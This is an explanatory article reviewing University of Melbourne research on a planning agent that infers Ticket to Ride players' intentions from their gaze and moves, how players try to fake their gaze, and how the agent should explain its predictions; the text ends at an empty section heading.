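# Ronal Singh and Joshua Newn on artificial agents that infer intentions from human gaze

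## What people can read from an opponent's gaze

Ronal Singh and Joshua Newn are computing researchers who worked with colleagues at the University of Melbourne between 2017 and 2021 on intention recognition, which means inferring from someone's observed behaviour what they are trying to do or will do next. They focused mainly on gaze, asking whether a program could infer a person's plans from where they look on a screen, and how it should report its conclusions to someone else. Nearly all of their experiments use the board game Ticket to Ride, in which players compete and hide their plans. Their program, here called the agent, predicts what one player will do and reports this to the other. The agent's explanations are therefore about its prediction of another person's actions, not about a plan of its own.

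The work was part of the University of Melbourne's *Multimodal human-agent collaboration* project, which brought together a Microsoft-funded centre for research on gaze, touch, voice and gesture input and the university's A.I. and Autonomy Lab. The project aimed to let people who are not AI experts pass knowledge to a planning program while it runs, through gaze and other channels, in settings beyond games. Singh was a research fellow on the project and Newn a PhD candidate. The other members were Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg, Frank Vetere and Eduardo Velloso. Singh is now a research fellow in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Queensland, according to its page *Dr Ronal Singh*. Newn has been a lecturer at RMIT University since October 2024, according to its page *Joshua Newn*.

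Before anyone built the agent, Newn ran two studies of how well people read gaze, published in 2017 and 2018. Singh is not an author of either.

### A game of hidden plans

The board in Ticket to Ride is a map of North America, with short train routes between neighbouring cities. At the start, each player draws ticket cards. Each ticket shows two cities, such as Dallas and New York, which the player has to connect with an unbroken path of routes. A finished ticket adds the points printed on it to the player's score, and an unfinished one subtracts them. On a turn, a player may draw cards or claim a route by placing trains on it.

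Players hide their tickets from each other, and only one player can claim each route. Secrecy is valuable because a player who guesses the opponent's path can claim a route in the middle of it and force a long detour.

A player therefore has intentions on two levels. Connecting the two cities on a ticket is a distal intention, or longer-term goal, while claiming a particular route along the way is a proximal intention. An opponent can normally infer these only from past moves, meaning actions that change the state of the game, and there are hardly any of those early in play.

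The game is convenient for experimenters. Newcomers can learn the rules in under 15 minutes, and players take turns, which gives them time to study their opponent. The map doesn't move, so each point on the screen always shows the same place. Experimenters can also often check a guess about which route a player wants against the routes the player later claims.

### Why looks come before moves

The Melbourne group used a type of eye tracker that sits at the computer screen. It has infra-red lights and an infra-red camera, and uses the camera's picture to estimate where on the screen the user is looking. In June 2018, Velloso and Miller wrote in The Conversation that an accurate consumer model cost as little as A$125.

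Sharp vision covers only about two degrees at the centre of the visual field, as Le, Singh and Miller (2021) explain in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*. To see a whole map clearly, a person has to move their eyes from spot to spot. The pauses, called fixations, last around 300 milliseconds on average, and the jumps between them are called saccades. Researchers mostly measure how often the eyes fixate on a target and for how long.

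*Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller, Newn and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why gaze can reveal a plan. People rarely act on something without looking at it first, so players tend to look at a route before claiming it. People also have less reason to look at places where they have already finished, so their gaze tends to reflect what they plan to do, while the record of moves shows what they have already done. Velloso and Miller give the example of a player who holds a ticket from Santa Fe to Seattle. The player would naturally look back and forth between the two cities, compare the paths between them and check the cards in hand, and could do all this before placing any trains.

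Gaze is hard to interpret because people are always looking at something, and an eye tracker cannot distinguish close study from idle staring. A player who looks at Denver for a long time may want it, may be wondering whether the opponent wants it, or may be thinking about something unrelated.

### Nine ways to show where someone is looking

Online players cannot watch each other's eyes as they would at a real table. Newn, Velloso and colleagues (2016) proposed restoring this ability with a gaze display, which shows live on one player's screen where another player is looking. They suspected from the start that players might use it to deceive. Gaze displays can take many forms, and earlier researchers, mostly working on cooperative tasks, had found them distracting and confusing.

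*Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (Newn, Velloso and colleagues, 2017) compared nine ways of displaying gaze. Some show the current point of gaze, some show its recent trajectory, and others show the area that has recently drawn attention.

The team first recorded four pairs of players. One player in each pair, the observed player, did not know that the opponent could see their gaze. From the recordings the researchers cut 27 silent clips of 20 to 60 seconds, one for each display in early, middle and late play. A separate group of 27 people, only two of whom had ever played the board game, then watched all the clips on a television. They had up to ten seconds to look over the board before each clip, and afterwards they marked on a paper map the area the observed player had been interested in and the routes that player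 was planning to claim.

The researchers chose spectators because spectators don't have to play the game themselves, so the results describe how well people can read gaze when they can give it their full attention.

Newn and colleagues scored the answers by precision and recall. For areas, precision is the share of the area a spectator circled that lay inside the true area of interest, and recall is the share of the true area that the spectator circled. Routes were scored the same way. The true routes were those the observed player later built, plus some that the researchers judged the player to have considered, based on the tickets, later moves and comments during play. The F-score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

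| Display | Family | What the viewer sees | Areas: precision / recall | Routes: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Point | A small translucent red dot | .54 / .47 | .35 / .18 |
| Cursor | Point | A large grey ring with a clear centre | .53 / .56 | .59 / .47 |
| Spotlight | Point | A red disc that fades towards its edge | .26 / .48 | .41 / .20 |
| Fixation | Trajectory | One still spot at a time, larger while the eyes stay nearby | .52 / .80 | .30 / .26 |
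| Scanpath | Trajectory | The last five clusters of fixations, joined by lines | .52 / .71 | .50 / .32 |
| Fixation trail | Trajectory | The last five fixations, with older ones fading | .54 / .62 | .40 / .19 |
| Heatmap | Area | Colours for how densely gaze fell over the last two seconds | .62 / .72 | .57 / .41 |
| Convex hull | Area | A shifting polygon around recent gaze | .27 / .50 | .20 / .08 |
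| Bee swarm | Area | Every gaze point of the last two seconds, inside a polygon | .46 / .64 | .60 / .36 |

Spectators predicted areas best with the heatmap, with an F-score of .66. They predicted routes best with the cursor (.52), followed by the heatmap (.48) and the bee swarm (.45). They also gave the heatmap the highest average ranking and felt most able to predict with it.

Newn and colleagues attribute the heatmap's success to timing. A dot usually moves on before a viewer can connect it with anything on the board, and several spectators complained that they couldn't follow the faster displays. A heatmap builds up and fades gradually, so it shows both where the player is looking and where they have just looked. It can also show several hot spots at once, such as the two ends of a path the player is considering. The convex hull covers a similar stretch of time but shows only an outline,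 not where the eyes are resting inside it, and spectators could learn almost nothing from it.

The ranking may not be reliable, because each display appeared in only three clips, and Newn and colleagues acknowledge that one unusual clip could shift a display's overall result. The cursor seems to be an example. Its recall for routes was .85 in the early clip, .37 in the middle one and .19 in the late one, so its first place depends heavily on the early clip. The preference ranking is also weak, since the researchers found no significant differences among the other eight displays once they removed the convex hull. Spectators were also poor judges of which displays helped them, rating the spotlight the most informative even though it had the lowest precision for areas.

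Newn and colleagues also report that prediction was worse in late play across all the displays. They think the main cause is that players shift from long-range planning to grabbing spare routes and blocking, though the board is also more cluttered by then and the remaining paths more crooked. The heatmap results do not fit this decline very well. Precision for areas rose from .44 in the early clip to .73 in the late one, and recall for routes rose from .29 in the middle clip to .63 in the late one. Each combination of display and game stage had only one clip, so it is hard to say whether the display or the clip explains this.

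A bigger gap, I think it fair to say of any such design, would be the lack of a comparison without gaze.

Newn and colleagues credit people with a "remarkable ability" to infer intent from all nine displays. The study cannot show how much of that ability came from gaze rather than the board, because no spectator saw a clip with the display switched off and spectators clearly used other cues, such as matching the colour of a card the player picked up to a route on the map.

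### Playing against someone whose gaze is visible

The next study included the missing comparison, and the person reading the gaze was now one of the players. In *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018), 20 pairs of people played Ticket to Ride against each other, with a live heatmap of one player's gaze on the other's screen. The players in each pair sat in separate rooms, as in an online game. The researchers told both players that their gaze would be tracked for later analysis, but did not tell the observed player that the opponent could see it.

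Players who saw the heatmap were better at discerning the opponent's plans. Singh and colleagues point out that a gaze display can reveal plans at the start of the game, before there are any moves to infer them from.

Yet the players who saw the heatmap did not play any better. Reading an opponent's gaze takes time and attention, and players who tried to work out the other side's strategy neglected their own. In the 2017 recordings, players who could see a gaze display were also drawn away from their own plans. Some players in the 2018 study did manage to balance the two, and they made only modest use of the heatmap. For instance, they could stop worrying about a part of the map if the opponent had never looked at it.

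### Hiding and faking gaze

All of this assumes an opponent who looks around naturally. In another round of the 2018 study, the players whose gaze was displayed knew it and began to control where they looked. Newn and colleagues sorted this behaviour into eight strategies, which Le and colleagues list as decoys, obstruction, gaze aversion, gaze scattering, gaze misdirection, gaze camouflage, information reduction and risk reduction.

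Players can hide their intentions by controlling where they look. In gaze averting, a player tries not to look at the cities and routes that matter, which is possible for a while because people can make out a target from the corner of the eye. In gaze scattering, a player looks all over the board so that no one place stands out. In misdirection, a player suggests a false intention by staring at a route they don't want, hoping the opponent will spend a turn blocking it.

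These tricks worked to varying degrees. A key result, according to Le and colleagues, was that even players who knew about the display could not stop revealing information through their gaze. They suggest that concealment is hard in a game like this because few people can hold a map of North America in their heads, so players have to keep looking at the relevant routes to plan.

Miller and Velloso, a co-author of the 2018 study, were less hopeful in The Conversation, where they wrote that people can infer some of an opponent's goals only if the opponent does not know about the monitoring. Both accounts can be true if the gaze data still contain honest looks but a human player, busy with the game, cannot tell which patches of colour are bluffs.

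The heatmap is demanding to read. It moves constantly, covers the map on which the player is trying to plan, and leaves all the interpretation to the player. The information was still useful, so in later work Singh, Newn and their colleagues tried to keep it without the distraction, using a program to follow the opponent's gaze and moves and report only its conclusions.

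## How the agent infers a plan from gaze and moves

Singh and Newn both worked on the program, whose first version Singh and colleagues described in 2018. It uses where the observed player has looked and which routes they have claimed as evidence of their intentions. The program scores the two kinds of evidence separately, then multiplies the scores to get a probability for each intention the player might have.

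Most earlier systems that inferred intentions from gaze learned from examples. Singh and colleagues mention one that learned from customers' glances at sandwich ingredients and predicted their choices about 83% of the time. Singh's group had too little recorded gameplay to train such a system, so they wrote rules by hand for how gaze and moves relate to plans. These rules also make a prediction easier to explain, because people can inspect the rule behind each number.

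### Scoring gaze

The program divides the screen into target areas, such as the individual routes and the cards on offer. It records a fixation when the player's eyes rest on one target for at least 60 milliseconds. For every target it keeps a running total of the looking time and of the number of looks, and combines them in a gaze score:

score = log(0.8 × total looking time + 0.2 × scaled number of looks)

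Looking time is in milliseconds, so the program multiplies the number of looks by 60, the shortest time that counts as a fixation, to put the two on a similar scale. Singh and colleagues chose the weights so that looking time would count for more than the number of looks. The program then divides each score by the sum of all the scores so that they add up to 1. The results are prior probabilities, the program's estimates of how likely each intention is before it considers any moves.

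The logarithm helps the program adjust when players change their minds. It keeps old looks but makes each further second on the same target count for less, so a new interest can catch up. Without it, a route studied for a long time early on could dominate for the rest of the game. Singh and colleagues considered giving old looks less weight as time passes, but a player who has settled on a plan may stop looking at it, and the program would then lose track of a plan that still holds.

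### Scoring moves

The score for moves comes from an approach called goal recognition as planning. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced it in 2009 and 2010, and researchers still build on it, as in *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026). The approach assumes that people try to reach their goals efficiently. A computer works out the best plan for each possible goal and rates a goal as more likely if the person's actions so far fit a plan close to the best one.

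Suppose a player starts from Santa Fe and claims the route to Denver. Oklahoma City is an unlikely destination, because the player could have gone there much more directly. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg are still equally likely, since in Singh and colleagues' example they are all the same distance from Denver. But if the player has been looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, that gaze makes Seattle the best guess.

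In Ticket to Ride, the program finds paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It makes four plans for each pair of cities. Two include the routes the player has already claimed, and two ignore them. Within each of these two groups, one plan minimises length and the other minimises the number of turns. The plan fit is the number of routes that a plan built around the player's moves shares with an optimal plan. Singh and colleagues count shared routes because players can claim the routes in a path in any order. They call this number a "cost difference", which is confusing because a higher number means a better fit.

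The planner simplifies the game by assuming that the player always holds wild cards, so it never has to estimate which routes the player has the cards to claim. It also assumes that the player only wants to complete tickets, whereas real players sometimes block each other or try to build the longest route for extra points.

### Combining the two scores

Bayes' rule describes how to update a prior probability in the light of new evidence. Here it gives:

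P(intention | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention | gaze)

The first factor on the right is the plan fit, and the second is the gaze prior. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the products to add up to 1.

This formula assumes that gaze and moves are independent given the player's intention, so knowing where the player has looked doesn't change the probability of their moves. This may not hold, since players usually look at a route just before they claim it. Singh and colleagues deal with this by discarding the looks at a route once the player has claimed it. They accept that gaze and moves are still connected, because both come from the same long-term goal and past moves affect where people look next. If the two signals overlap, multiplying them counts some evidence twice and makes the program too confident. This matters less if the program only has to rank the routes.

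In an invented example, a player has looked at three routes, and their moves so far fit the first route twice as well as either of the others.

| Route | Looking time | Looks | Sum inside the log | Natural log | Gaze prior | Plan fit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 ms | 10 | 2,520 | 7.83 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.59 |
| B | 600 ms | 4 | 528 | 6.27 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 120 ms | 1 | 108 | 4.68 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 |

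For route A, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 10 × 60 = 2,520. (The final probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of differences in looking time. The player looked at A for 25 times as long as at C, yet A's prior is only about 1.7 times as high. Without the logarithm, the priors would be 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. If the player stared at A for another three seconds without looking away, its prior would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44. The priors also depend on the unit of time. If the same times were given in seconds, the logarithms for B and C would be negative and could not serve as probabilities.

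In this model, a long look counts for little more than a short one. Whether the player has looked at a route at all seems to matter more, because the program plans only with routes the player has fixated on at least once. Much of the benefit of gaze may therefore come from shortening the list of candidate routes rather than from the exact priors.

### The test on 20 games

Singh and colleagues tested the program on recordings of 20 games, which lasted about 21 minutes on average. The set-up was the same as in the 2018 heatmap study. The researchers entered the state of each game by hand and ran the program with and without the gaze data. They counted a prediction as correct if the route was among the program's ten highest-ranked, out of 79 on the board.

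Precision was 0.71 with gaze and 0.47 without it. Gaze improved the result in 16 games, made no difference in three and made it worse in one. It also lengthened the inference horizon, which is how many seconds before a move the program correctly predicts it. The horizon averaged 327 seconds with gaze and 233 without. Computing time was about the same, at 76 and 79 milliseconds, so the program is fast enough to use during play.

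The precision of 0.71 is hard to interpret as a hit rate. When Singh and colleagues counted only the program's top choice, precision fell to 0.55 with gaze and 0.23 without. Precision normally rises when a list gets shorter, provided the best guesses come first, so this figure behaves more like recall, the share of the player's routes that the program identified. In The Conversation, Miller and Velloso presented the top-choice figures as how often the program correctly predicted the player's next move, although the 2018 paper describes the aim as predicting the next several moves. The comparison between the versions with and without gaze is still sound because Singh and colleagues scored both in the same way. Gaze more than doubled the figure for the top choice.

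Gaze made precision worse in only one game, in which the players kept trying to block each other. The planner has no goal for blocking. Players who block also change their intentions quickly and act on them almost at once, so the gaze record accumulates looks from abandoned plans. The logarithm probably makes this worse, because it preserves old looks. Singh and colleagues suggest filtering out old inferences or ignoring gaze when it becomes too noisy, but leave both for later work.

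The Melbourne group also compared the agent with people who read the opponent's gaze from a heatmap, using data from the 2018 study. The agent had an F-score of 0.57 for recognising plans, and the people had 0.37. People sometimes fixed on a wrong prediction and overlooked the alternatives. The group reports that the agent was better at identifying the likely path even when the person knew which cities the opponent had to connect. The agent had some advantages, such as a complete record of every look, and the result applies to a game whose possible goals and paths a computer can list. Still, the result gave the group a good reason to let the agent do the predicting in its later work.

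### Can players fool the agent?

These results all come from players who had no reason to hide their gaze. In The Conversation, Miller and Velloso mentioned unpublished results showing that deceptive gaze fooled the program less than it fooled people. Singh, Miller, Newn and colleagues later published this claim in *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020).

The 2020 version of the model predicts both single routes and distal intentions, which are the pairs of cities on the tickets. It also models vision more realistically, in that a fixation also gives some credit to nearby targets, with less credit the farther away they are. The evaluation used data from 40 players, including some who were deliberately misleading their opponent.

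With natural gaze, combining gaze with moves improved accuracy by 22% and gave correct predictions about 90 seconds earlier. With deceptive or otherwise unreliable gaze, the combined model was 9% more accurate than a model that used only moves or only gaze. The combined model ranked first with both natural and deceptive gaze, as the 2020 paper concludes, but its lead seems to have been less than half as large when gaze was unreliable.

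Le and colleagues (2021), who included Singh but not Newn, tested the claim under harder conditions. They designed a simpler game in which 30 people steered a vehicle across a grid to one of several possible destinations. Each person played ten maps in each of three rounds. In the first round they drove to the real goal, and in the second they took a path that would mislead an observer. In the third they also knew that a program would use their gaze to infer the goal, and they tried to mislead it with their eyes as well. Le and colleagues then ran the models on these games and on 40 players' data from Ticket to Ride.

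The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The older model is from 2018, so the results do not directly test the changes made in 2020.

| Game and behaviour | Moves alone | Older gaze-plus-moves model | Corrected gaze-plus-moves model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, natural path and gaze | 0.829 | 0.697 | 0.753 |
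| Navigation, deceptive path, natural gaze | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.336 |
| Navigation, deceptive path and gaze | 0.427 | 0.284 | 0.425 |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 0.307 | 0.457 | 0.740 |
| Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.949 |

In the navigation game, deceptive gaze made the older model clearly worse than one that ignored gaze. Natural gaze also lowered its score when the path was honest, but helped when the path was deceptive, which makes sense because the moves were then misleading. Le and colleagues think gaze adds little in this game because players can easily remember where one red square is and don't need to keep looking at it. Gaze was still useful in the first fifth of a game, when there were few moves to interpret.

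How well the older model performed in Ticket to Ride depends on the measure. Its area under the curve with deceptive gaze was barely higher than with moves alone, but it gave the routes players went on to claim an average probability of 0.45, compared with 0.12 for moves alone. The navigation game results contradict the broad claim that the 2018 method is robust to deception, though deceptive gaze still seems to contain useful information when the task forces people to keep looking at the board.

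### The honesty correction

Le and colleagues tried to repair the model with a number that they call the honesty degree. People who want to mislead an observer often stare at a false target for unusually long, so the program treats long looking as suspicious:

honesty = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (looking time − 350)))

At a looking time of 350 milliseconds, the honesty degree is exactly 0.5. It falls steeply around that point, from about 0.99 at 250 milliseconds to less than 0.01 at 450. The program multiplies each intention's gaze probability by its honesty degree, so a target that the person has looked at for a suspiciously long time loses most of its probability.

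The correction also moves credit from such targets to other places on the screen, on the theory that a deceiver watches the real goal from the corner of the eye. In the 2020 model, this kind of credit was highest near the point of gaze. Le and colleagues reversed this, so the credit rises with distance up to an angle of 80 degrees, and the farthest targets on an ordinary desktop screen get the most. They also dropped the logarithm, arguing that the earliest looks are the most reliable because deceivers choose their real goal at the start and hide it afterwards.

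Le and colleagues based their 350-millisecond threshold on the length of a single fixation, which averages about 300 milliseconds, and they describe long average fixations as the sign of deception. But their formula uses the total time a person has spent looking at a target, so it would treat an honest player who studies a route carefully as deceptive. Three ordinary looks of 200 milliseconds each add up to 600, which gives an honesty degree of about 0.000004. In the invented example above, the formula would move almost all the probability from routes A and B to C, which the player glanced at only once.

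If the program follows the formula as written, the results are hard to explain. In the navigation game with deceptive gaze, the correction raised the score from 0.284 to 0.425, which only matches the score from ignoring gaze, though the corrected model found the real goal earlier than the model that used moves alone. In Ticket to Ride, the score rose to 0.949, and the corrected model did better with deceptive players than with natural ones, possibly because the wrong answers in that test included the cards, the tickets and the players' profiles as well as other routes. People look at their cards a lot, so a penalty on long looking would lower the ranking of these areas whether or not anyone was trying to deceive. The natural and deceptive data also came from different players.

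The evidence is stronger that deception changes gaze in ways a computer can measure. In the navigation game, deceptive players looked longer at false goals, less at the real one, and farther from the vehicle they were steering. Le and colleagues combined looking time and distance from the vehicle into an overall honesty score, which was clearly lower in the round with deceptive gaze. This score could help the agent decide when to distrust gaze, even if the correction for individual routes needs more work.

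### Gaze-based recognition since then

Most later work comes from robotics, where people usually want the machine to understand them. Singh and Newn co-authored one such paper, *Towards a Gaze-Informed Movement Intention Model for Robot-Assisted Upper-Limb Rehabilitation* (Crocher, Singh and colleagues, 2021). The recent model most similar to the Melbourne one is in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026). It uses Bayes' rule to combine an operator's gaze with the motion of a robot arm, and makes a similar independence assumption. The robot takes over more of the work as it becomes more certain which object the operator wants. In a test with 20 people, this cut retrieval time by at least 61% compared with two other methods. Other systems replace the handwritten rules with large pretrained models. *Intent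 at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on images and text to infer what a user wants from their gaze, without task-specific training, while *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025) adds a step in which the user confirms the system's guess. Misleading gaze is still a problem. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), a glance at a recipe sheet led the model to predict the wrong action. These systems mostly infer which object someone wants or what they will do with it next. In *Gaze-based intention estimation* (2023), Belardinelli found that higher-level intentions were harder to capture, and she left plan recognition out of her review partly because gaze and similar cues do not allow predictions very far ahead. The Melbourne model's horizon of more than five minutes is unusual by that standard, but it relies on a fixed map and a planner that already has the rules of the game.

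## What the agent should say and how it should explain itself

The program outputs a ranked list of routes with a probability for each, but a player in the middle of a game would rather hear that the opponent is heading for New Orleans. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider described a similar mismatch in 1960, writing that people think most easily in terms of goals while computers work from step-by-step instructions. He thought this might be the most serious obstacle to close cooperation between people and computers.

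Singh and Newn published the next study in 2019 with Prashan Madumal, Velloso and Vetere. They did not want to make up the agent's messages themselves, so they gave people the agent's job and studied what those people wrote.

### Playing the part of the computer

In an ordinary Wizard of Oz study, a participant uses a seemingly intelligent computer system whose responses come from a hidden researcher, the "wizard". J.F. Kelley, who originated the method, explains in Usability Body of Knowledge's *Wizard of Oz* that the wizard often sits in another room and intercepts all communication between the participant and the system. Designers can test a system this way before building it, but they still decide how it talks.

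The Melbourne group "inverted" the method by having participants play the part of the computer, without telling them that it had no real users. The 20 participants each believed that two people were playing Ticket to Ride in other rooms, and that their job was to help one player by predicting what the other would do. In fact they were watching a recording from the 2018 heatmap study, with the observed player's undisguised gaze laid over the board. Each participant saw a different game because the researchers wanted messages about as many situations as possible.

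To maintain the deception, the experimenter announced a fixed starting time, supposedly to give both players time to learn the game. A chat program imitated a busy player by replying automatically after a short delay or not at all. Most replies were brief acknowledgements, and a few expressed doubt.

Participants typed their prediction in one box and their explanation in another, and had to fill in both before they could send a message. They could word the messages however they liked. The researchers asked them to be helpful and to earn the teammate's trust by being open about how they reached their predictions.

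### What people wrote

The participants sent 249 messages, or about 12 each, though one person sent four and another sent 23. No two people watched the same game, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between games. The researchers removed small talk and most of the messages that gave advice instead of a prediction. They kept advice that implied a prediction and gave a clear reason for it, such as a suggestion to block a route because the opponent kept looking at it. They also split messages that contained two unrelated predictions. This left 246 messages for analysis.

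They then reduced each prediction to a template, such as a path from one city to another through a third. This gave 45 formats, which they merged into a few that differed in how abstract they were. Some predictions named a whole path and others only a region. For example, one participant wrote that the opponent was interested in the west coast.

People often hedged their predictions with words such as "maybe" or "I think". The researchers decided that the agent should also hedge in ordinary language instead of giving confidence percentages. If two plans were about equally likely, the agent would mention both.

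The explanations ranged from a bare remark that the opponent was looking at certain routes to detailed accounts of where, when and how often the opponent looked. Participants relied heavily on gaze as evidence. The researchers think this is because gaze is available throughout the game, even when the opponent has made hardly any moves. The set-up probably also encouraged it, because the heatmap was always on screen and participants had watched four short clips before the game, meant to make them think about how to predict, particularly from gaze.

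Participants worked in two ways, and some switched between them. Some sent as many predictions as they could type, for fear of leaving out something the teammate needed. Others thought about the opponent's overall strategy and sent fewer, more carefully reasoned messages, especially when their prediction had not changed. The researchers compare these approaches with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. The comparison is loose, since a person can type a quick message after thinking hard.

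In interviews, participants said they had difficulty finding the best explanation and did not know what to write when they were unsure how they had arrived at a prediction. They also found it hard to judge how much more the opponent had looked at one part of the board than another, or how many turns would pass before a predicted move. The agent keeps running totals, so it should be better at comparing looking times.

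This method is good for collecting wording. Machine learning researchers have used a similar one to give a dialogue system its first examples. But how people explain a prediction doesn't prove what a listener needs. No real teammate judged the messages, and participants could not learn from the scripted replies which wordings were confusing or annoying. Participants also only had to watch and write, whereas an assisted player has to read the messages while planning their own game. The researchers chose participants for their good English, which may have made the explanations more elaborate than most people's. They also required an explanation with every prediction, so the study cannot show how often people would offer one unprompted.

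The analysis also examined only the wording of the messages and didn't check whether the predictions came true. People who read a heatmap in the 2018 study often misjudged the opponent's plans, so some of these explanations probably supported wrong predictions.

### A rule for explanations

In *Nonverbal Communication in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), Newn, Singh and colleagues turned their findings into a rule for the agent. An explanation can draw on where the observed player has looked (Og), the moves they have already made (Oa) and the move they will probably make next (Ia). The symbols Og and Oa come from the 2018 model. Ia is a proximal intention, which the program has to infer.

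Gaze is part of every explanation, and the rest depends on the situation:

| Condition in the rule | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| The agent has observed moves | Gaze and past moves |
| A next move is likely | Gaze and the likely next move |
| Otherwise | Gaze, past moves and the likely next move |

The last case cannot be right as written. "Otherwise" should mean that the agent has seen no moves and does not expect a particular next move, but then it has neither to report. The first two conditions can also both be true, and the rule does not specify which takes priority. The group presumably meant the agent to use all three ingredients when it has both past moves and a likely next move to report. Even then, the rule would not cover explanations based on gaze alone, although participants wrote such explanations and the agent might need them early in the game.

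The group's worked example uses all three ingredients. It predicts that the opponent is building a path from Washington to New Orleans through Nashville, and adds "in the South East" to help the reader find it on the map. The explanation is that the opponent has already claimed part of the path and has repeatedly looked at the routes between Raleigh and Little Rock, which lie on either side of Nashville. The message then forecasts that the opponent will probably claim the route from Nashville to Raleigh next.

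The agent's message about the opponent's plan ends with a forecast of their next move. The agent observed the looks and claimed routes included in the message, but it inferred the next move from the same data as the rest of the prediction, so the forecast adds no independent evidence for the plan. The forecast is still useful because it shows the assisted player where to block and lets them check the agent by seeing whether the opponent makes the move.

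### Explaining a person and explaining a prediction

The group took the labels for two of its ingredients from Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, who study how people explain behaviour. Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002) distinguishes a person's reasons from the causal history of those reasons. Reasons are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to decide on an action. Suppose someone asks why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason. "Because she is a tyrant" gives a causal history, because her character may have led to the punishment but she did not consider it when deciding. Malle's *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997) found causal histories in only about 10% of people's explanations of intentional behaviour.

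The Melbourne rule calls past moves a "causal history of reasons" and the likely next move an "intentional action". Neither label fits very well. A route that a player has already claimed can be part of the background to their next decision, because it leaves less of the path to build, but the agent uses it in its message mainly as a clue to where the player is going. Malle and Knobe treat an intentional action as something that people explain, not as part of the explanation. They also report that observers rarely explain a person's actions by citing other actions, which is what the agent does whenever it mentions past moves.

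The labels fit badly because Malle and Knobe's theory covers people's reasons for acting, while the agent's explanations mostly give evidence for its predictions. For example, the opponent's reason for claiming the route from Nashville to Raleigh is that they want to connect Washington and New Orleans. The agent's evidence for this is what the opponent has looked at and claimed so far.

The psychology gives some support to the choice of what the messages should be about. Malle reports that in students' thought records and passages from three novels, observers wondered more about intentional than unintentional behaviour, by 67% to 33%. They also wondered more about behaviour they could see than about hidden thoughts and feelings. Someone watching an opponent would therefore probably want to know about moves and the plans behind them.

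### How much to reveal

For the question of how open the agent should be, the Melbourne group drew on a model of transparency developed for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on situation awareness, which involves noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. They describe three matching levels of information that an agent can provide:

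1. its current state, goals and intended actions
2. the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints it has considered
3. the outcomes it expects, including how uncertain they are

This model is about an agent that acts, such as a robot that can report where it is going and why. The Ticket to Ride agent reports where its opponent is going, so the model's levels apply only by analogy. The opponent's predicted plan takes the place of the robot's own plan, the opponent's gaze and past moves take the place of the robot's reasoning, and the opponent's likely next move is the projection.

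There is some evidence that all three levels can help. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when its display covered all three levels than when it covered only the first two, and their workload was no higher. Adding details about the robot's uncertainty did not help further in that task, but other studies the paper reviews found that such details improved how well people and machines performed together. It is therefore reasonable to have the agent express its uncertainty, though the evidence is not settled.

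Chen and colleagues do not think people always need all three levels. When time is short, an operator may only need to know what the agent proposes to do and what it expects to happen. More information also takes more effort to read. A short prediction with no explanation might therefore suit a player in the middle of a turn. The inverted study could not include such messages because every message had to contain both a prediction and an explanation.

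Chen and colleagues also warn that transparency should not always increase trust. People who can see clearly how an unreliable system works should trust it less. But the researchers told the Melbourne participants to use their explanations to build trust. People trying to do that may leave out reasons to doubt a prediction, which an assisted player needs when the agent is wrong.

The agent also has to decide when to send a message. Newn and colleagues conclude that it would need to know what the assisted player already knows and whether a new message would help. The participants did part of this without instructions, sending more predictions early in the game and fewer once the opponent's plan was clear.

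### A model that people can inspect

The group also argues that the agent can explain itself because of the kind of model it uses. According to *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*, models that learn from examples are opaque, so there is little prospect of explaining their inferences. Newn and colleagues call their own model "white-box", meaning that people can examine the algorithms and data structures behind its predictions.

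This helps with the Washington to New Orleans message. The program counts the looks at each route, so it can determine whether the opponent has looked "repeatedly". It also records the claimed routes and can compare them with the path it has planned. It can take the likely next move from its ranking of the routes. A system that produced only a probability would provide much less material for an explanation.

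People can inspect the model, but the agent's explanations may still not show what made the difference to a prediction. The rule includes gaze in every explanation, even if past moves alone would have produced the same prediction. An explanation may also overstate the importance of gaze, since the logarithm in the gaze score limits the effect of repeated looks. Before citing gaze, the agent could check whether it had changed the prediction by running the model without it, as Singh and colleagues did in their test, but the rule does not require this.

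Later researchers addressed this more directly in *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023). Their model uses weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It can be used to explain why a goal is unlikely as well as why one is likely, so in principle it could show a player why the opponent is probably not heading for some other city. Like the Melbourne rule, the model builds on a study of how people explain such predictions. Its developers then also tested it with 60 people, who watched an agent play the puzzle game Sokoban and read the model's explanations of its predictions.

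## How players responded to the agent's help

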